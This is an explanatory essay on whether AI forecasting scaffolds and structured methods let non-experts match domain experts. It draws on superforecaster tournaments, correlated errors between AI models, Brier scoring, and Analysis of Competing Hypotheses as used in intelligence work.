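# Can AI scaffolding let non-experts produce credible analysis outside their field?

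## What would it mean for a non-expert's AI-assisted analysis to be credible?

AI scaffolding means the procedures and software that guide a person through an analysis with an AI model. The procedures are called structured processes, and examples include a checklist, a matrix of hypotheses or a routine for scoring forecasts. The software, called a scaffold, breaks a task into steps for the model, searches for evidence, runs several attempts and combines them. A domain expert has training and experience in the field a question belongs to, while a non-expert lacks that training but may be skilled in another field. Forecasters and intelligence analysts argued about how far a good procedure can make up for a lack of expertise long before AI models made it easy to try.

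In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes asking an AI forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He had read about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. After five minutes and $8 in credits, the system returned a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The accompanying text described several requirements that would all have to be met, and the obstacles to meeting them: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work have failed against them, the project's own timeline was tight, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the United States has no routine count of colds that could prove a decline.

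Alexander then tried a system from another company, Preseen, and got 8.8%. A superforecaster, a person chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

### What the agreement is worth

How much such close answers confirm one another depends on how easily they could all be wrong together, and the two AI systems could fairly easily be wrong together. Forecasting companies usually build on a general-purpose model from one of a few laboratories, and these models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and recorded how far each probability was from the outcome. On average, two models' errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1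 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging *n* errors with an equal correlation *r*, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), three models at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

The 0.77 correlation somewhat overstates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have identical errors on this measure, so some of the correlation reflects surprises nobody could have foreseen. Spiro also used older models, with one prompt and no web search. But Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found much the same with newer models in a scaffold that searched the web. On 113 questions, blending GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing in a model they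 had trained specifically for forecasting gained about 2.7 points.

Better models don't give more independent second opinions either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both missed a question on one large set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. Switching providers may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one.

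The human superforecaster is probably the most independent of Alexander's three sources, but he gives no account of her reasoning, and the top of her range is twice the bottom. He learned from the 8.8% estimate by Preseen's system that 7% was not a quirk of one program. If Preseen's system had returned 40%, he would have known that at least one answer was badly off. He learned much less from 8.8%, because if one system missed a fact about virology, the other could easily have missed it too.

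### Correct, credible, believed

Alexander asked about the forecast, "But is it true?" An analysis is correct if its conclusion is true or, when the conclusion is a probability, if events of that kind happen about as often as it implies. It is credible if the evidence available to a reader justifies trusting it. It is believed if readers trust it, for whatever reason.

An analysis can be correct, deserve trust or be believed without the other two being true. A guess may be correct with nothing to make it credible, and a forecast from a proven method may deserve trust and still turn out wrong. Alexander's reaction to one pair of forecasts shows how belief can differ from both. He asked the same two systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause his movement has put money and energy into. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance, but he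 kept his hopes because he thought the question was outside what such systems are probably good at. He may be right, but he did not raise that objection to a forecast about colds in 2040, where it applies equally, and he concedes that this is "a bad look".

People's trust in an AI agent can also fail to match the quality of the work they do with it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science task with the same AI agent. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but raters did not score their work higher. With 20 participants, this evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers present it as a source of hypotheses.

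### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether a probability was correct. If colds do halve by 2040, the 7% forecast will look foolish, but events with a 7% chance happen about seven times in a hundred. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance occur. Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely. Someone who knows that half of a set of events will happen can be perfectly calibrated by giving each one a 50% chance, without knowing which half will happen.

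The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between a forecast, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Researchers average the score over many questions. The forecaster who always answers 50% averages 0.25, while a calibrated one who can sort the same events into a 90% group and a 10% group averages 0.09.

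On the colds question, the 7% forecast will score 0.005 if the rate does not halve and 0.865 if it does. The 8.8% forecast will score 0.008 or 0.832. In the likelier case, the two systems' scores will be almost the same. Even a large mistake would be hard to detect. Suppose the real chance is 20%. A forecaster who gave 20% would beat one who gave 7% by an average of (0.20 − 0.07)² = 0.017 per question, but luck moves the gap by about 0.10 on any one question. It would take around 150 independent questions of the same sort to distinguish the difference from luck at the usual two standard errors.

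Nobody has 150 settled forecasts about diseases fourteen years ahead, so a reader has to rely on the forecasting record for other questions. That record has become good. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark, a running test on future events. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Alexander notes that most of the testing concerns things like the next election or a war within the year. How far skill at those questions carries over to forecasts for 2040 is a matter of judgement.

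Scores from different studies can't always be compared directly, because researchers use more than one scale. Some add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, the 80% forecast gets 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and constant 50% answers get 0.5. ForecastBench now uses a "Brier Index", which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100%, where higher is better and an uninformed guess gets 50%.

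### Five steps of an analysis

Scores measure the end product, so seeing where knowledge of a field matters requires breaking the work into stages. A convenient division is framing the question, gathering evidence, drawing inferences, checking, and reporting. Scaffolds mostly take over the middle stages. Cassi AI's system, which leads ForecastBench, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final number. When agents do this much, as Ma and colleagues put it, the person's role shifts to framing the problem, deciding what to delegate, and verifying the results.

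Framing a question already takes some knowledge of the subject. Alexander points out that halving colds could mean halving the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. If everybody who now has four colds a year had two, the total would halve but the number of people catching colds would stay the same. FutureSearch's answer referred to US respiratory infections, though the question was about colds worldwide. One of its four reasons, the lack of a count of colds, affects whether anyone could prove a halving, but somebody deciding whether to support the project cares whether colds will halve.

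For evidence, the system's text cited a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that "found no significant reduction in infections". The trial exists, and the description fits its main result. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted air-cleaning appliances in the common areas of four Australian care homes. The infection rate was 9% lower with the appliances on, which could easily be chance (the confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 9% higher). But they had sized the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it had little chance of confirming a small one. A second analysis, added because the trial ran longer than planned, showed a statistically significant 12.2% fewer infections per week, though such analyses deserve less weight than planned ones. A reader who knows trials would call the result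 inconclusive and leaning towards a small benefit, but other readers would take the system's sentence to mean that the technology had failed.

The clearest error in the text was one of inference. The objection to the project was that less than $500 million would have to cover final trials, approval and mass deployment, but the founders do not plan to pay for all of that. According to *Ending respiratory infections*, Intercept's announcement of the project, the fund carries products through phase 2, the mid-sized trials that first test whether a drug works, and expects pharmaceutical companies to take over from there. Someone who knows drug development would instead ask whether those companies will step in.

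Another doubt is whether halving infections requires both preventive drugs and air cleaning. Intercept argues that both are needed to eliminate viruses, which means protecting about 67% of people where each infected person would infect three others. Halving infections is a lower bar. A drug that met Intercept's targets, preventing 75% of symptomatic infections with 60% of people taking it, would cut symptomatic infections by 45% directly, and by more if it also reduced transmission. The drug alone might therefore come close to halving them, but the system's text lists the adoption of sprays and the cost of air cleaning among conditions that must all be met. This doesn't show that 7% is too low, since no such drug exists and 2040 is close for a product that millions of healthy people would take.

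Checking AI-assisted analysis is hard to hand over entirely to software. Software can confirm that a source exists and contains the quoted words, but choosing among conflicting AI answers requires information from outside the models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A Colombian lawyer could often have said which minority answer was right. People who know a field are also the most likely to notice when a source is missing from a long list.

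The way an analysis is reported determines what people repeat. The system's text ended by calling the halving of colds an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", but readers cannot tell whether the 7% allows for such acceleration or assumes there will be none. Anyone who repeats only the number drops this condition, which could be the most important part because AI may speed up drug discovery.

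### How common such work is

The best figure on how often people use AI for work outside their occupation comes from OpenAI. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified a random sample of work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight occupation groups and found that 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. Most of the sample was generic work such as writing emails. Without those messages, the share rises to 43.5%.

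Ma and colleagues cite the 16.8% as a share of workplace ChatGPT use, which is looser than the original, because Chin and Richmond counted messages, not hours or projects. Much of what they counted is not analysis. For example, the most common marketing task among people outside marketing was developing promotional material. But they also excluded messages that belonged to none of their eight groups, including those about healthcare, so they would not have counted a question like Alexander's. They did not observe how good the output was, whether anyone used it, or whether a specialist looked at it first.

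## Can generalists with a good forecasting process match domain experts?

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about twenty years of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked them, for instance, how likely a government's share of power was to grow, shrink or stay the same, and later checked what had happened. The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that nothing would change.

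Many readers of Tetlock's book concluded that well-informed amateurs can match specialists. Paal, in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision-making*, goes further, saying that curious newspaper readers outperformed the experts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed all the studies they could find on the question in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts. When they reread it, they found that Tetlock mainly compared experts forecasting in their own area with experts forecasting outside it. He called the outsiders "dilettantes" and defined the word only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. So Tetlock had shown that a narrow specialism added little to a professional's general training, but he had not shown that people without such training do as well.

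He also found that experts who drew on many theories and sources, whom he called foxes, consistently made better forecasts than hedgehogs, who explained everything with one theory. This suggested that forecasters might improve by working in a better way, even if they learned nothing new about the subject.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, they wanted to know whether training forecasters, bringing them together and combining their judgments would improve accuracy. Five teams from universities and industry competed from 2011 to 2015, and Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won.

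Every question, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year, had a deadline and a definite answer. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. IARPA added up Brier scores over time, so a team gained by moving towards the right answer early. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best result was being on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the score on this measure at 47% for chance and 75% for the average individual.

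The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of them on 199 events. Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015) reports that 64% had some postgraduate training, and that the most accurate were better than the others at spotting patterns, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about geopolitics. The volunteers had no access to classified records and most had never worked as analysts, so they count as non-experts, but they had relevant knowledge.

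The project tried four ways to improve forecasts. The least demanding was training, about an hour of reading that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, revise in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues analysed all four years and found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

Teamwork added about as much. The researchers assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to about twenty online teams averaging 15 people. Team members shared information and debated their reasons, but each still submitted an anonymous forecast, so nobody had to side with the majority in public. The teams did about 10% better than the individuals.

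Selection had the largest effect. Each year the researchers named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. Paal puts their advantage over the whole group at 30 to 40%. They were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days. If luck had put them in the top 2%, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but they improved. That improvement may have come partly from working with other good forecasters and partly from effort. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each question, and Paal points out that if superforecasters just worked much longer, employers would have less to learn from them.

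A tournament in Norway partly separates selection from the other effects. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment collected forecasts from 1,375 people on 240 questions, which looked 521 days ahead on average, about four times as far as the American tournament's questions. Participants had a week to answer, could not revise their forecasts, and worked without training or teams. According to Paal, the best of them still scored 0.36 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.37 for the American superforecasters' first forecasts. The top Norwegian group also beat defence researchers who had access to classified information. Paal finds it surprising that the Norwegians did equally well without training or teams, but each figure is relative to that tournament's own average, and the ordinary Norwegian forecasters were worse than the American ones. Some of the top group's lead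 may also be luck, if the organisers picked its members by their scores on the same questions.

### Combining forecasts and extremising

The fourth method was aggregation, which means combining many people's forecasts into one. The simplest way is to average them. The project's statisticians did better by giving more weight to people with good records and those who updated often, and by then pushing the result away from 50%, which they called extremising. If *p* is the combined probability, the extremised one is

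p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where *a* is a number above 1 that the statisticians choose by testing which value works best on past questions. With *p* = 0.70 and *a* = 2.5, the top of the fraction is 0.70^2.5 = 0.410, and the other term in the denominator is 0.30^2.5 = 0.049. The result is 0.410 / 0.459, or about 0.89. A forecast of 0.50 stays at 0.50, and a forecast of 0.30 falls to about 0.11.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than the individual forecasts because each forecaster may know only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then learns a different fact that alone would justify 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who knew both facts should go higher. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two together give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The formula raises the odds to the power *a*, so it gives the same answer when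 *a* = 2. If both people had learned the same fact, 70% would be right and the forecast should not be extremised.

Extremising therefore improves a crowd's forecasts only when the crowd is underconfident. Under the Brier score, the better of two forecasts is on average the one closer to the true frequency. The midpoint between 0.70 and 0.89 is about 0.80, so moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.89 helps if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 80% of the time, and does harm if they happen less often. For a single event that doesn't happen, the change worsens the score from 0.49 to 0.80.

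This may explain why the method helped ordinary forecasters more than superforecasters, who had already shared much of their evidence in their teams. According to Paal, the tournament's best forecasts were the extremised judgments of small superforecaster teams, but they beat the combined forecast of all the project's participants by only about 10%. An organisation without superforecasters can therefore get much of the benefit by combining many ordinary forecasts well.

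### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about the project is that its top amateurs beat professionals who had secret information. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper for the project's spin-off company, Good Judgment, describes them as "over 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts forecasting the same events". If that were right, it would be strong evidence that a good process can replace both expertise and access to secret information.

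The figure first appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. A participant in the project had told him that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Later writers usually cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues. That paper cannot have been Ignatius's source, at least in its final form, because it covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth had closed when his column appeared.

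Goldstein and his colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with access to classified information bet points on events. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores. That percentage is the difference in scores, not in how often each was right. If the scores are on the doubled scale, which the project usually used, someone who always gave 66% to the outcome that happened would score 0.23, and someone who always gave it 73% would score 0.15.

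The method that scored 0.15 was All Surveys Logit. It took the most recent forecasts from some of the people who had entered probabilities directly instead of trading in a market, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Leech and Yagudin at first described this as a result for superforecasters. In the comments on their review, Tim Oliver objected that the pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment confirmed that the pool was mixed. The project's researchers had made the same mistake in a 2017 article.

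Goldstein and his colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had scored, which tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this probably matters little. But the plain average of the project's amateur forecasts, without weighting or extremising, was notably worse than the analysts' market.

The fairest test compares the analysts' prediction market with the one the project ran for some of its volunteers. In 2022 Leech and Yagudin judged that the two markets had performed about equally well. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, they put the amateurs' advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A 10% improvement on the analysts' score of 0.23 would be about 0.21, so roughly 0.02 of the 0.08 gap reflects who made the forecasts,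 and the other 0.06 reflects how the project collected and combined them.

Leech and Yagudin infer that the analysts would have closed much of the gap if someone had combined their forecasts just as well. This is plausible but untested. In other experiments, the choice between a market and a poll mattered less. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* found that self-reported probabilities were "at least as accurate" as market prices when aggregated well. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that using elite forecasters instead of ordinary ones made a substantially larger difference than using a poll instead of a market. The analysts' market may have been unusually weak because few people traded in it. The gap may also have arisen because the project gave its volunteers gift cards, or because analysts put too much weight on information simply for being secret.

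It is also unclear from the public record whether the analysts were domain experts on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that analysts specialise while the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts chose their own questions, so they may have kept to what they knew, or they may have chosen unfamiliar topics as a break from their normal work. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) adds that the traders were a small group of volunteers. If many of them were working outside their specialties, Goldstein compared two crowds of generalists, one with secret information and the other with a better method of combining its views.

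Mandel was responding to Stastny and Lehner, who had tried to test the written reports that analysts normally produce. They had asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities the reports implied, and had found the market significantly more accurate. But how accurate a report appeared depended heavily on who read it. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who were better forecasters also extracted better forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98, though across only five people). Mandel had earlier worked with Alan Barnes on forecasts that strategic analysts had made in their own jobs, and in Policy Options he described the results as grounds for "cautious optimism". The professionals' ordinary work may therefore be better than the 30% claim suggests.

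In its reply to the review, Good Judgment conceded most of this. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that its own imprecise wording had added to the confusion. They then made an indirect comparison. In the year after Goldstein's study, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which did about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. This is a reasonable guess, but the two years had different questions, and there may be a real difference between the superforecasters' market and All Surveys Logit even though it was not statistically significant.

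None of this casts doubt on superforecasters' skill. Leech and Yagudin were 99% sure that good forecasters beat the public and 95% sure that they beat simple statistical models. But they found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and only one, unpublished, that compared crowds of each. In that study, the forecasters did about 3% better. Their 2023 essay describes what is apparently the same project, which covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. The margin is hard to interpret because the experts had volunteered to make forecasts and so were probably better at it than most of their colleagues.

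### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A later tournament put superforecasters and domain experts on the same questions from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. The questions concerned AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

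Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

This parity is not very impressive, because individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from merely cautious ones. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. *Expert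 Political Judgment* also found that neither expertise nor forecasting skill could clearly beat a simple rule.

The two groups differed most on AI. Both thought the progress that occurred was unlikely, but the experts gave it two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
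| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These outcomes are closely related, so they are not four independent tests. On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

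Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood better how fast the models were improving, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, and that expectation happened to be right for AI. Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

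### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The most favourable recent result for generalists comes from a survey about a trial whose results were not yet out. The nonprofit Active Site was testing whether AI models help novices with molecular biology lab tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median superforecaster predicted 8% for novices with only the internet and 16% for those who also had AI models. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts were in between. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

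The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the worst predictions. A likely reason is that the question was about how beginners manage with little instruction rather than about virology, and someone who has done the work for years may have forgotten how hard it is at first. A generalist could start from how often beginners fail at unfamiliar technical tasks.

The statistical evidence is weak, though. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the difference had a p-value of 0.065 for the group with AI models and 0.179 for the group without. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were really equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Comparing superforecasters with both kinds of expert gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. When the researchers redrew their sample at random many times, superforecasters had the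 lowest forecasts in more than 75% of the redraws, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This ordering may well be real, but there is still a considerable possibility that it arose by chance, and all the predictions were about one trial. Every group also overestimated how much AI would help. The superforecasters expected the models to double the success rate, but the models made no detectable difference.

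Parry and colleagues also ranked respondents on 12 questions whose answers were known. The top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Those five were a sixth of the biosecurity experts, so group medians don't show much of the variation within groups. A reader who wants a good forecast would do better to look for individuals with good records than to choose between professions.

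### Forecasts of AI progress

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI with the previous 18 months of progress and found that expertise had helped (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a best score of only 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

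Together with the 2022 tournament, this makes a fair case that superforecasters did badly on AI. The usual method of starting from past frequencies and moving away only on good evidence works well when the world mostly stays the same, but badly when progress is fast and speeding up, which people who follow the field may notice sooner. But almost all the surprises in Todd's period were in one direction, which makes the most optimistic group look like the best forecasters regardless of what it knows. Company leaders could also see unreleased models and partly controlled the outcome. The climate results show that the same optimism can fail elsewhere.

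Generalists don't always do badly on AI either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts covered a shorter period than those in the 2022 tournament, and the respondents had seen the recent jumps in performance. Some errors that seem to come from a lack of expertise may therefore come from a lack of recent information, which generalists can acquire more easily.

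### When does field knowledge pay?

Field knowledge helps most when it gives a forecaster evidence that others lack. In early December 2021, US intelligence agencies called the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine "notable", and they later raised it to "very high". Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters still gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. Leech and Yagudin cite this as a success for the intelligence agencies. By contrast, they note that Metaculus users predicted American COVID-19 cases and deaths better than a panel of experts. Most of the relevant data were public, so the experts had little private information.

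Some questions are also too technical for generalists. Leech and Yagudin write that people without deep training mostly won't understand questions in research mathematics, and that untrained intuition also fails quickly in physics. A tournament on world politics doesn't test this, because any well-read person can understand a question about whether a president will stay in office. The finding that generalists roughly match experts comes mainly from questions of this kind and from questions about whether a measured quantity will pass a threshold.

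On such questions, domain experts seem to lack mainly forecasting practice, since they rarely make numerical predictions and then learn how accurate they were. A short course and regular scoring can partly fix this. Experts with forecasting experience did best on the 217 disease questions, which fits this explanation, although people who learned both may have been unusually able to begin with. The result also fits what Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said in reply to the review, that forecasters and experts should work together wherever possible.

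Good generalist forecasters rely on what specialists write, the models they build and the data they collect. The studies measure how well people forecast when this work already exists, so they cannot show that a good process would work as well without it. In a field with little published work, the generalist's advantage would probably shrink.

Accuracy over a few months or years may not carry over to longer forecasts. Tetlock's earlier work suggested that experts' forecasts more than five years ahead were close to random guessing. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so readers cannot use short-term records to decide who is right about the long term.

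Tournaments also leave out the part of an analysis where knowledge of the field may matter most. The organisers choose the questions, word them precisely and decide what will count as an answer, so the forecaster only supplies a probability. Decision-makers often want something other than a probability. The superforecaster Michael Story recalled that, according to Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, some of the most useful material in government during the pandemic explained how the disease was likely to spread and what could be done about it, rather than forecasting. Brier scores don't measure the quality of that kind of explanation. Writing good questions is also difficult. The Norwegian tournament took less than half a researcher's annual work in total, and most of that went on producing the questions.

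## Do structured techniques make intelligence analysis more accurate?

Intelligence analysts, unlike forecasters in a tournament, often have to work out what is happening from incomplete and unreliable reports, then explain their conclusion to someone who may act on it. Their agencies teach them structured analytic techniques, procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and Jack Davis developed early versions in the United States, where analysts at first treated them as optional.

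Intelligence agencies began to require structured techniques after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, because intelligence failures had contributed to both. The case for the invasion relied partly on an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on biological weapons (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). A 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence production, and Britain introduced similar reforms. Agencies mostly adopted the techniques because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*). The US government's 2009 handbook describes one of them, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), as "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence.

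### How ACH works

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and neglecting the rest. An analyst goes through eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
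4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the "inconsistent" ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would confirm or undermine them.

The matrix below comes from an exercise by Karvetski and Mandel in which the analyst must decide whether a graffiti suspect belongs to a gang or is a street artist. They used the scoring of a common ACH program, which gives more weight to evidence the analyst rates as credible and relevant. A hypothesis loses 4 points for each "very inconsistent" item if both ratings are high, 2 if both are medium and 1 if both are low. It loses half as many for an "inconsistent" item.

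| Evidence | Credibility and relevance | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A background check finds that the suspect is "likely" a street artist | Medium | Very inconsistent: 2 | Very consistent: 0 |
| An informant of unknown reliability says street artist | Low | Inconsistent: 0.5 | Consistent: 0 |
| A completely reliable informant says gang member | High | Very consistent: 0 | Very inconsistent: 4 |
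| **Points against** | | **2.5** | **4** |

ACH therefore ranks "gang member" as more likely. Only evidence against a hypothesis counts, so a hypothesis gains nothing from being very consistent with an item. Heuer took this rule from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can disprove a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Hardly any single report could disprove "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". They also show that if four items strongly support hypothesis A and one counts strongly against it, A ranks below a hypothesis B that has almost no support and one mild item against it.

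### When ACH and Bayes' rule disagree

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on evidence. It multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier each piece of evidence would be under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the analyst in the graffiti case takes "likely" to mean 75%, thinks the doubtful informant is right 55% of the time and thinks the reliable one is right 95% of the time. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1, rise to about 3.7 to 1 after the doubtful informant's report, and fall to about 0.19 to 1 after the reliable one's. That is a 16% chance of a street artist and an 84% chance of a gang member, so Bayes' rule ranks the two hypotheses in the same order as ACH.

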